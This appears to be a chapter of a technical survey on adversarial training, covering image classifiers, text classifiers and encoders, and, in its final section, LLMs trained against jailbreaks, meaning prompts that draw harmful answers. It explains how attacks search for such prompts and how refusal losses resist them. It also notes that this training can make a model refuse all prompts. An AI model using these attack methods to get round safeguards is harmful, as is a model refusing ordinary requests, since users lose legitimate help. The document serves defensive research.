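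*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) more directly adds a second inner search, over the weights, to keep the robust loss low when the weights move a little. If ρ(w) is the robust loss at weights w, the method adds a sharpness penalty, ρ(w + v) − ρ(w), where v is a change to the weights chosen to raise the loss. The total is ρ(w + v), so training minimises the loss at the perturbed weights. The method limits the size of v in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights, since a change of a given size matters more in a layer with small weights.

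In a comparison in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), weight perturbation reached 56.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.42% for the early-stopped PGD network of Rice and colleagues, which was twice as wide. It is less clear why the method works. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) found that the loss surface becomes much less flat during robust overfitting, and that more robust networks tend to be in flatter regions. This is a correlation, and whatever prevents overfitting might also produce flatness.

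### Why robust learning can need more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already found that, under attack, a network could classify almost all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. They proposed that the dataset was too small for robust learning, and proved that this can happen in a simple model.

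Each example in the model has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and an input x with d coordinates. The input is yθ\* plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, where θ\* is a fixed vector of length √d that the learner doesn't know. The standard deviation σ may be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4).

Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ\* is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. A learner with one example can use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, y × score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the prediction is almost always right. The noise in w has little effect because it mostly cancels in the sum.

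An adversary can stop the noise from cancelling. As in the earlier linear example, an adversary who can change each coordinate by up to ε can lower y × score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Here noise makes the average |wᵢ| about 4, so with ε = 0.5 the score falls by about 20,000 and the prediction flips. If the learner averages yx over ten examples, the noise in each weight shrinks and the average |wᵢ| drops to about 1.5. The adversary can then lower the score by only about 7,500, and the prediction stays correct under nearly every attack.

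With n examples, the noise in the averaged weights is σ/√n. To keep the adversary's gain below the signal, εσ/√n must stay below a constant, so n must grow in proportion to ε²σ², or ε²√d at the highest noise level. Ordinary learning still needs only one example. Schmidt and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every learning algorithm, linear or not. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is close to one half, the same as always predicting one class.

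The need for extra training examples depends on the kind of data. In a second model, each coordinate is +1 or −1, with some flipped at random. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding layer sharply reduced the number of training images needed. This helps explain why robust accuracy reached about 90% on MNIST when it was below 50% on CIFAR-10.

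Real photographs follow neither model, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 needs. The experiments also suggest, however, that robust accuracy needs more data. When Schmidt and colleagues varied the amount of SVHN data, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### Synthetic images

Most of the recent gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have come from training on generated images. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reached 60.6% with images from a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step. Images from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator, helped much less.

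Wang and colleagues kept an existing training recipe but replaced its generated images with ones from a newer diffusion model. Each epoch still used 50,000 images, 20% to 30% of them from the original data, so it took no longer than before. With one million generated images, a 70-layer network reached 65.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Accuracy rose to 67.92% with five million generated images and to 70.69% (the figure used in the comparison with certified networks) with 50 million.

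The runs with more images also trained for longer, but the extra training probably explains little of the gain. On a 28-layer network with one million images, doubling the epochs and batch size added only 0.6 points. Increasing the images to 50 million and doubling the epochs and batch size again added another 3.2 points. Clean accuracy also rose, to 93.25% on the larger network, and robust overfitting disappeared.

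Better images can replace a great many worse ones. One million images from the new generator gave the 28-layer network 63.35%, while an earlier group had needed 100 million from an older generator to reach 63.38%. (Wang and colleagues had picked their million as the best-scoring fifth of five million.)

Generated images help even though the CIFAR-10 generator learned only from the original training images, presumably because it supplies plausible variations that the classifier would not otherwise see. Results on Tiny ImageNet suggest that generated images help much more when the generator has learned from additional data. Robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images, 23.40% with a million from a generator trained on Tiny ImageNet, and 31.30% with a million from a generator trained on the full ImageNet collection.

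### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach could improve with larger networks and more generated images. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images. The images came in seven grades of quality, with FID (Fréchet inception distance) ranging from 35.54 to 1.65. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is lower for better images. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image once, so the results reflect the value of new images rather than repeated ones.

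They fitted the test loss under a 40-step PGD attack with the formula

L = A / N^α + B (1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E (1 + FID)^η

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third remains no matter how large both become, but it is smaller for better images. This remaining loss was 0.56 at an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images.

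The formula predicted the losses well for two grades of images that were not used to fit it. It fitted the worst grade poorly, but a more complicated formula that covered all seven grades led to similar conclusions.

Image quality also affects how to divide additional computation between a larger network and more images. For ten times the computation, a simpler fit for the worst images gives a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With images of FID 1.76, the factors are 3.6 and 2.7. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' 70-layer network was too large for the amount of data used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of its size on more data, and it reached 71.59%.

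Their best network has 94 layers. It was trained on 500 million samples, drawing on 300 million different synthetic images, and training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

From there the fitted curve rises slowly and levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Matching human accuracy, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This estimate extrapolates nearly nine orders of magnitude beyond their largest run, so the exact number is unreliable. It is safer to conclude that, with these networks and this training method, another few points of accuracy will take far more computation.

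Debenedetti and colleagues were even more pessimistic. They trained 320 networks with different sizes, losses, numbers of attack steps and training lengths, and found that the best AutoAttack accuracy grew as computation to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation would raise an accuracy of 60% to only 61.4%. But they used at most one million synthetic images, so extra computation mostly went into larger networks and longer training on the same data. Their formula also has no upper limit, so it can't be used to test the claim that accuracy levels off at 90%. The studies share an author, Kailkhura, so they are not fully independent.

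The best network in the earlier study reached 60.14%. One of its configurations copied a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, but Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92% and could not explain the gap. Differences of two or three points between papers may therefore come from details of the training code.

### Attacked images that people misread

The training loop keeps the original label, which is wrong if an allowed change alters what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether this happens at 8/255 on the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the clean ones, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

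The three people got about 64% of the attacked images right, about 25% below their accuracy on the clean versions. If the other 7,371 images were all labelled correctly, accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. 727 images were invalid, and some of these showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had drawn a recognisable object of the wrong class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

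This is good evidence that some errors counted in the benchmark are not real errors, but weak evidence for their exact share. Three researchers from one team are a small sample, and they also misread some of the clean pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. Their score could also overstate how robust people are, because the attack was designed to fool the network, not people. The agreement between the human figure and the fitted ceiling, both near 90%, could be partly luck.

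Bartoldson and colleagues also found early signs of the problem with invalid images during training. An outer step on such an image teaches the network, for example, to call a picture of a cat a dog.

### Records as of 2026

The 94-layer network still ranks first on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Its accuracy is 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on that list, none published after 2024, so the list may omit stronger recent networks. Newer work reports small gains. For example, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier on a diffusion model's internal representations, which raises a 28-layer network's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

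RobustBench ranks ImageNet models by AutoAttack accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10, so the two rankings can't be compared directly. The top ImageNet models include more recent architectures than the wide residual networks that lead on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used the top 24 ImageNet models as of February 2025, seven of which belonged to or built on the ConvNeXt or Swin families. These scores measure robustness only to small changes in each pixel.

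### Training on one perturbation set and testing on another

A network trained to resist one kind of change may not resist another. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* compares three limits on changes to CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values from 0 to 1: at most 0.03 per pixel value, a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, and a sum of absolute changes of at most 12. None of the three sets of allowed changes contains another. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.7, which exceeds the second limit. That limit allows one value to change by 0.5, which exceeds the first. The third allows twelve values to go from 0 to 1, which exceeds both of the others.

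The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images. The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack of all three kinds.

| Training | Clean (%) | Per pixel (%) | Euclidean (%) | Sum (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel limit only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Euclidean limit only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| Union, worst of three searches | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
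| Union, average of three searches | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Union, joint search | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

A model trained with a per-pixel limit scores 57.3% under the Euclidean limit, close to the 61.6% of a model trained for that limit, but it does poorly against large changes in a few pixels. A model trained with the Euclidean limit handles the other two kinds of perturbation more evenly.

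Training on the union can use a separate search in each set, keeping either the worst result or all three. The joint search, called multi steepest descent, works from a single current point. At each iteration, it tries one step of each kind and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. It raised accuracy against all three kinds of attack from 34.9% to 47.0%. If the separate searches were exact, the worst of their results would already be the true maximum over the union, so the 12-point gain suggests that much of the apparent conflict between perturbation sets came from poor optimisation.

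On CIFAR-10, training with the joint search lowered accuracy by 2.7 points against per-pixel changes and by 2.2 points on clean images, compared with per-pixel training. The drop against per-pixel changes was much larger on MNIST. At a limit of 0.3, the network trained only on per-pixel changes had 90.3% accuracy and the jointly trained network had 62.7%. But the per-pixel network had only 13.6% accuracy under a Euclidean limit of 2 and 4.2% under a limit of 10 on the sum of absolute changes. The jointly trained network had 58.4% accuracy against all three.

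The rounding that makes MNIST easy helps explain this. The per-pixel networks learned filters that act as thresholds, which remove changes of 0.3 but not a large change to a few pixels. The thresholds also cause gradient masking. In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked a per-pixel MNIST network using PGD with a Euclidean limit of 4, and the network kept 92.8% accuracy. They then averaged the gradient over randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, which gives a useful direction where the loss is flat, and accuracy fell to zero. A limit of 4 is large for MNIST, but the attack still reduced a network to 41% accuracy at a limit of 2. They did not see this effect on CIFAR-10.

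Better searches may not remove the conflict entirely. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that in a simple statistical model, robustness to one kind of change must reduce robustness to another. They also built attacks that mix two kinds of change, which lowered accuracy further because the union of two sets of changes does not contain mixtures of the two. Progress on ImageNet, where training is slow, has been modest. *Generalist++* (2025) reports a gain of 0.95 points against a union of per-pixel and Euclidean changes.

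## Experiments on text classifiers and pre-trained encoders

Adding 8/255 to a pixel value gives another valid image that nearly always shows the same thing. Text has no changes this small. A classifier receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token corresponds to a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its position and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these vectors differ by 1 in two coordinates, so with a limit of 0.1 per coordinate, the original is the only real text in the perturbation set. A limit large enough to allow one substitution allows all of them, including "good" to "bad", which reverses the correct label of a film review.

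A language model turns each token into an embedding, a row of real numbers from a table learned along with the model's other weights. These numbers can change by small amounts, so the inner search can run on them. It can also run over lists of acceptable substitutes for each word. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) chose embeddings in *FreeLB*, partly because a word's meaning depends on its context. They were unsure how anyone could swap words and be certain of preserving the label without human checks.

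### Adversarial and virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, joined the embeddings of a text into one long vector s and took a single step:

r = ε g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇ₛ L(θ, s, y)

This is the counterpart of FGSM when the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length. Training minimises the loss on the clean text plus the loss at s + r.

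A text classifier can weaken adversarial perturbations by enlarging its word embeddings, because it learns their scale, whereas the scale of pixels is fixed. Suppose the vectors for "good" and "bad" are 1 apart and ε is 0.5. If training multiplies every embedding by ten and divides the next layer's weights by ten, the predictions stay the same, but the two words are now 10 apart and a perturbation of size 0.5 has little effect. Miyato and his co-authors prevent this by normalising the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, weighting each word by its frequency.

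Their second method, virtual adversarial training, replaces the label with the model's own prediction. The adversary looks for the change that moves the prediction furthest:

max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r) )

Here p is the model's distribution over classes, and KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p log(p/q) over the classes. It is zero when the two distributions are equal. The formula contains no labels, so the method can also use unlabelled text. TRADES later applied the same kind of stability term to images.

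As in TRADES, the search starts from a small random vector d, because the divergence has its minimum at r = 0 and its gradient there is zero. Near that point, the divergence curves more in some directions than in others, so the gradient at d points more towards the directions of greatest curvature than d itself does. The method takes one step of length ε along this gradient.

Miyato and his co-authors tested both methods on the IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled texts. The classifier was a recurrent network pre-trained to predict the next word.

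| Training | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39 |
| Random noise, labelled texts | 7.20 |
| Random noise, all texts | 6.78 |
| Adversarial | 6.21 |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91 |

Adding random noise to all the texts gave about 40% of the gain from virtual adversarial training, so most of the benefit depends on choosing the direction of the perturbation. Adversarial training also changed the embeddings, moving "bad" from the third-closest word to "good" to the nineteenth. Ordinary training had placed the two close together because they describe the same nouns.

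Virtual adversarial training can also reduce accuracy. On Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of film-review snippets with fewer than 10,000 labelled examples, it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on unlabelled text outweighed the loss on labelled text. Adding the ordinary adversarial loss lowered the error to 16.6%.

"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" proposed perturbing word embeddings only as a regulariser, to keep the classifier from overfitting. The method was no longer meant as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker usually can't reach the embedding layer. Most later work on embeddings kept the aim of improving accuracy on clean text.

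### FreeLB

BERT and RoBERTa are pre-trained encoders. They first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text by filling in missing words, and then learn a specific task from labelled examples, a stage known as fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues added adversarial training to fine-tuning. PGD with K steps trains on the last point it reaches and wastes the earlier ones, even though each backward pass could also give a gradient for the weights. FreeLB uses them all:

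1. Add a small random change δ to the embeddings of the whole text, with Euclidean length at most ε.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass, and add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total.
3. Move δ a distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and shorten it to length ε if it is longer.
4. After K rounds of steps 2 and 3, update the weights once with the total.

This approximately minimises

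E [ (1/K) Σ max over δ ∈ Iₜ of L(θ, X + δ, y) ], summed over t = 0, …, K − 1

where X contains the embeddings and Iₜ is the set of changes within αt of the random start and no longer than ε. The set I₀ contains only the random start, so with K = 3 a third of the weight gradient comes from plain noise. Unlike Free adversarial training, FreeLB holds the weights fixed during the search, so its changes don't go out of date.

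Dropout complicated the search for adversarial perturbations. It switches off random units during training, so each step attacked a slightly different network. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large had a median accuracy of 85.6%. FreeLB reached 87.1% with fresh dropout at every step and 88.1% with the same units switched off throughout the search.

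On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. An ensemble of RoBERTa-large models trained with FreeLB scored 88.8, compared with 88.5 for the earlier RoBERTa entry.

Zhu and colleagues describe their adversary as strictly stronger than one that changes words, because it can reach embedding vectors that match no word. This is true only if the perturbation set also contains the vectors of the substitute words. They tested robustness with 2,000 steps of PGD on the embeddings and found that FreeLB reduced the largest rise in loss, but they did not attack the models with real text.

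### SMART and ALUM

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, returned to the virtual adversarial loss for fine-tuning:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of D( f(x + δ), f(x) ) ]

Here x contains the embeddings and f gives the model's predictions. For classification, D is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. For regression, it is the squared difference. The limit ε is 0.00001 per coordinate, λ is between 1 and 5, and the search takes one step.

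SMART also penalises predictions that move far from those of a running average of earlier weights. With both the adversary and this penalty, BERT-base rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs. These figures don't separate their effects.

In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) applied the same adversarial loss to pre-training and called the method ALUM. They kept the limit of 0.00001 and the single step, but dropped the penalty on updates. The virtual loss suits pre-training because the "correct" word for a blank is often one of several that fit. They gave the adversarial term a weight of 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning.

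ALUM trained BERT-base for a million steps, with the adversary in the second half. The comparison includes a useful control, a model trained for 1.6 million steps without an adversary.

| Test | Ordinary, 1m steps | Ordinary, 1.6m steps | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| MNLI (accuracy, %) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
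| ANLI (accuracy, %) | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |

SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Longer training alone gave between a third and a half of the gain on the first three tests. This control took roughly as long to train as ALUM, whose adversarial steps each need two extra forward passes and one extra backward pass. The remaining gain is therefore good evidence that the adversarial term helps.

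The last two tests give weaker evidence about security. Adversarial SQuAD adds distracting sentences to the passages, and people wrote the ANLI examples to fool earlier models. Both are fixed collections, whereas a real attacker would search for weaknesses in the model being attacked.

### Why clean accuracy often rises

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images, so gains on clean text are surprising. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial pre-training on unlabelled data may resolve the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because FreeLB raised accuracy when applied only during fine-tuning, on labelled examples. Liu and colleagues also suggest that changes to embeddings stay closer to natural data than changes to pixels do, but they did not test this.

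Scarce labels explain part of the gain from adversarial training. With RoBERTa-large, FreeLB added 3.6 points on CoLA, a grammar test with 8,500 training sentences, and only 0.4 points on MNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs. The two tests use different measures, so the comparison is rough. Large datasets can still benefit. Miyato et al.'s adversarial training cut the error by 12%, from 0.90% to 0.79%, on DBpedia, which has 560,000 labelled encyclopedia entries, and by 16% on IMDB, which has 25,000 labelled reviews.

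The size of the perturbation set probably matters more. A change of 0.00001 per coordinate almost certainly doesn't reach another word's vector, so the label stays correct and the model loses little by ignoring the change. At 8/255, an image network has to resist changes large enough to alter what some pictures show. Image classifiers can also gain accuracy when the aim is regularisation. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) reported the best results of the time on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with few labels, using its method plus a small addition to the loss. The contrast between text and images therefore depends partly on whether the training aims at accuracy or defence.

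Later experiments showed that the gains on text are less general than GLUE results suggested. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned BERT-base on a wider range of tasks. FreeLB, SMART and plain PGD training each added about one point on MNLI. Across five other tasks, including reading comprehension, dialogue and commonsense reasoning, their average scores changed by +0.1, −0.1 and −0.8 points respectively. On RACE, a reading test from school exams, all three methods lost at least two points.

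A minor setting such as the step size can determine whether the method helps. On HellaSWAG, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, ordinary fine-tuning scored 39.4%. FreeLB scored 39.8% with a step size of 0.001 and 36.6% with a step size of 0.1. This fits the explanation based on the size of the perturbation, although the two runs differed only in step size, not in the limit on the perturbation.

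Wu and colleagues propose another cause. On the harder tasks, the perturbations caused errors in the final classification layer but barely changed the encoder's output, so the encoder learned little from them. Their method, CreAT, also optimises the perturbations to change that output, and it raised the average on the five tasks by 2.0 points. But training with perturbations optimised only to change the encoder's output lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 83.5%, so disturbing the encoder isn't enough by itself.

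Random noise doesn't explain all the gains either. On MNLI, Wu and colleagues measured 84.1% accuracy with noise and 85.2% with adversarial perturbations. But on the dialogue test DREAM, noise produced 0.6 points of the one-point gain.

### Searching over word substitutions

A defence has to work on text that an attacker can write, which is the reason for searching over substitutions. Three common attacks find their candidates in different ways. PWWS takes synonyms from a dictionary, TextFooler takes words with nearby embeddings, and BAE asks a language model which words fit the gap. The number of combinations rules out an exhaustive search, so attacks like TextFooler are greedy:

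1. Remove each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls.
2. Starting with the most important word, try each permitted substitute and keep the one that lowers this probability most.
3. Move to the next word, and stop when the prediction changes or no words remain.

An average IMDB review has 239 words. With eight substitutes per word, a greedy search needs at most 239 + 8 × 239 = 2,151 forward passes. This is far fewer than trying every combination of substitutes, but three steps of PGD on the embeddings need only three forward and three backward passes. Greedy search can also miss two substitutions that change the prediction only when made together, because it rejects both if each alone raises the probability of the correct class.

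Because of this cost, the most common method, according to Raina and colleagues, runs an attack once on an ordinarily trained model and adds the resulting texts to the training data. It does not discard these texts and search for new ones as the weights change. ASCC is a compromise that uses gradients to search over weighted averages of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. This region is the simplex that appeared in certified training, but ASCC searches it instead of bounding the loss over it.

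Raina and colleagues compared these approaches using DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes. ASCC trains on the region between permitted synonyms, while PGD and FreeLB can move the embeddings in any direction. The augmented model was trained on texts from DeepWordBug, an attack that edits characters. The table gives accuracy on clean text and under each attack.

| Training | Clean (%) | BAE (%) | TextFooler (%) | PWWS (%) | DeepWordBug (%) |
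|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| PGD | 88.2 | 33.7 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| FreeLB | 88.7 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 33.6 | 15.1 | 23.5 | 26.8 |
| DeepWordBug augmentation | 87.1 | 34.7 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 37.4 |

Restricting the search to synonyms gave no advantage against the three word-level attacks, and ASCC did worse than ordinary training under TextFooler. Training on character edits worked about as well as any other method against word substitutions. The gains were small for every method, and all the models still misclassified about two thirds of the texts or more under word-level attacks. Clean accuracy fell slightly in every case, though the drop for FreeLB was within the variation between runs.

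A larger perturbation set may help adversarial training on embeddings. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) tested defences against word substitution under the same constraints and found that FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB, beat the others, including methods published years after FreeLB. FreeLB++ uses a larger Euclidean limit and more search steps (*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, 2022). FreeLB++ also raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points on AG News, a news topic dataset, so a larger limit does not always reduce accuracy.

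### Overconfidence that looks like robustness

A greedy attack relies on the model's probabilities to choose substitutions, so a model can defeat it by reporting uninformative ones. This was the fault behind the misleading DDi results on text. Raina and colleagues produced the same effect without any training, by dividing a finished model's class scores by a temperature T:

p(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σⱼ exp(l_j / T)

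where l_c is the score for class c. Changing T never changes which class has the highest probability. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points in a two-class problem, and a substitution cuts the lead to 1. At T = 1, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, which tells the attack that the substitution helped. At T = 0.05, both probabilities are so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1.

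The next table gives the accuracy of one DeBERTa model under attack, with its outputs rescaled in different ways. The model's prediction on any given text is the same in every row.

| Outputs the attack works with | TextFooler (%) | PWWS (%) | DeepWordBug (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Overconfident | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Overconfident, then calibrated | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
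| Underconfident | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| Underconfident, then calibrated | 21.9 | 27.6 | 31.5 |
| Underconfident, temperature chosen by attack | 17.8 | 20.9 | 22.0 |

Accuracy under TextFooler rises from 18% to 54% entirely because the attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. This resembles gradient masking in images, but here attacks that use no gradients also fail.

To remove the illusion, the tester calibrates the model by choosing the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled texts. The tester then attacks the calibrated copy and tries the resulting texts on the original model. This worked on overconfident models but not on underconfident ones. For those, Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature at which an attack on held-out texts succeeds most often. This search takes far more queries, which the operator of a public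 model might notice.

The same problem appeared in models trained with PGD and ASCC when the training code divided each weight gradient by its length. PGD training then seemed to give 58.0% accuracy under TextFooler, but this fell to 17.7% after calibration. Reported gains against attacks that use the model's output probabilities are therefore hard to trust unless accuracy is also measured after calibration, which takes little compute.

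### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also propose raising the temperature during training to obtain real robustness. At T = 200, a lead of 2 points gives the correct class a probability of only 0.5025, and a probability of 0.88 requires a lead of 400 points. Training therefore pushes the scores of different classes further apart, which should make it harder for a few substitutions to reverse their order. All figures below are accuracies after calibration, so overconfidence should not inflate them.

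| Training | TextFooler, T = 1 (%) | TextFooler, T = 200 (%) | PWWS, T = 1 (%) | PWWS, T = 200 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 18.8 | 26.8 | 21.4 | 31.5 |
| PGD | 17.7 | 24.6 | 25.2 | 31.5 |
| FreeLB | 19.5 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 30.0 |
| ASCC | 15.1 | 27.4 | 23.5 | 30.9 |

The higher temperature helped every method and lowered clean accuracy by roughly one point. Once the temperature was high, the inner search added almost nothing, and a model trained with no adversary did about as well as the others with a fraction of the computation. The TextFooler result for that model varied by 4.6 points between runs, and Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work. Even so, a new adversarial method for text classifiers should have to beat this simple baseline.

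### Text scoring models in 2026

FreeLB is still a standard point of comparison. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses it as the adversarial training baseline, with three steps and limits between 0.15 and 0.6, following the original settings.

Newer tests focus more on attacks that add text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that score text, such as rerankers, which order search results, and reward models, which rate answers. An attacker can raise these scores by inserting content into the text. Neither PGD training on embeddings nor training with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose token swaps, reliably protected against this. For reward models, stronger PGD training was sometimes associated with weaker resistance to inserted sentences.

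Training on inserted content gave the clearest protection against insertions, but this protection typically transferred less well to token swaps and other small edits. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent protection. A better search over embeddings would not solve the insertion problem, because it only changes the vectors of tokens already in the text, while inserting a sentence adds new tokens. Several of the study's training methods improved robustness while keeping or improving the models' usefulness on ordinary text, which supports the older finding about clean performance.

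## Adversarial training of large language models

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep the correct label for an input when the input changes. A chat model has no such label, but its developer wants it to avoid harmful answers to any prompt, including prompts unlike those in the training data. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) call this requirement output safety and contrast it with the label invariance of classifiers. Under output safety, an attack can change a prompt's meaning, because the prompt matters mainly as a possible trigger for a harmful answer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a model trained not to give one.

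### The refusal objective

Each training example contains a harmful request x, a harmful answer to it and a refusal. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a model to make the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the loss on one example as

L = log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

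where p is the probability that the model writes that answer after the changed request.

Suppose that, on the plain request, a model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.01 and the refusal 0.90. The loss is ln 0.01 − ln 0.90 = −4.50. The inner search then finds a perturbation that moves the two probabilities to 0.30 and 0.20, and the loss rises to +0.41. The outer step holds this perturbation fixed and changes the weights to push the loss back down. If the probabilities at the perturbed request become 0.05 and 0.70, the loss is −2.64. (Real answers have much smaller probabilities, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.)

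A low loss guarantees less here than for a classifier, because the loss depends only on the probabilities of the two answers. At the perturbed request in the example, those answers together have only half of the probability. The other half is spread over every other text the model could write, including other wordings of the harmful answer.

The loss also has no lower limit. Cutting the probability p of the harmful answer from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by 2.30, and so does every further tenfold cut, even though the answer is already very unlikely. Mazeika and colleagues proposed using −log(1 − p) for the harmful answer. Once p is 0.01, reducing it further can lower this loss by at most about 0.01. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. They kept log p and added cut-offs to stop training from pushing either term too far.

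The inner search used by Xhonneux and colleagues raises only the probability of the harmful answer and leaves out the refusal term. Danskin's theorem assumes that the search and the outer step use the same loss, so it does not strictly cover this method, just as it did not cover BETA for images. Xhonneux and colleagues mention running a separate search for each term, but this would take more computation.

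### Why training needs ordinary data

Every request in these examples is harmful, so a model that refuses everything would have a very low loss. To prevent this, training adds a second loss on ordinary conversations:

−log p(useful answer | ordinary request)

If the model gives a useful answer a probability of 0.5, this loss is 0.69. If the model refuses nearly everything and the probability falls to 0.0001, the loss is 9.21. Mazeika and colleagues found that they needed this term to keep the model from refusing all prompts.

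One can instead penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original model and the trained one on ordinary requests. This keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour without training it to imitate a particular set of answers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, found that this penalty generally worked better.

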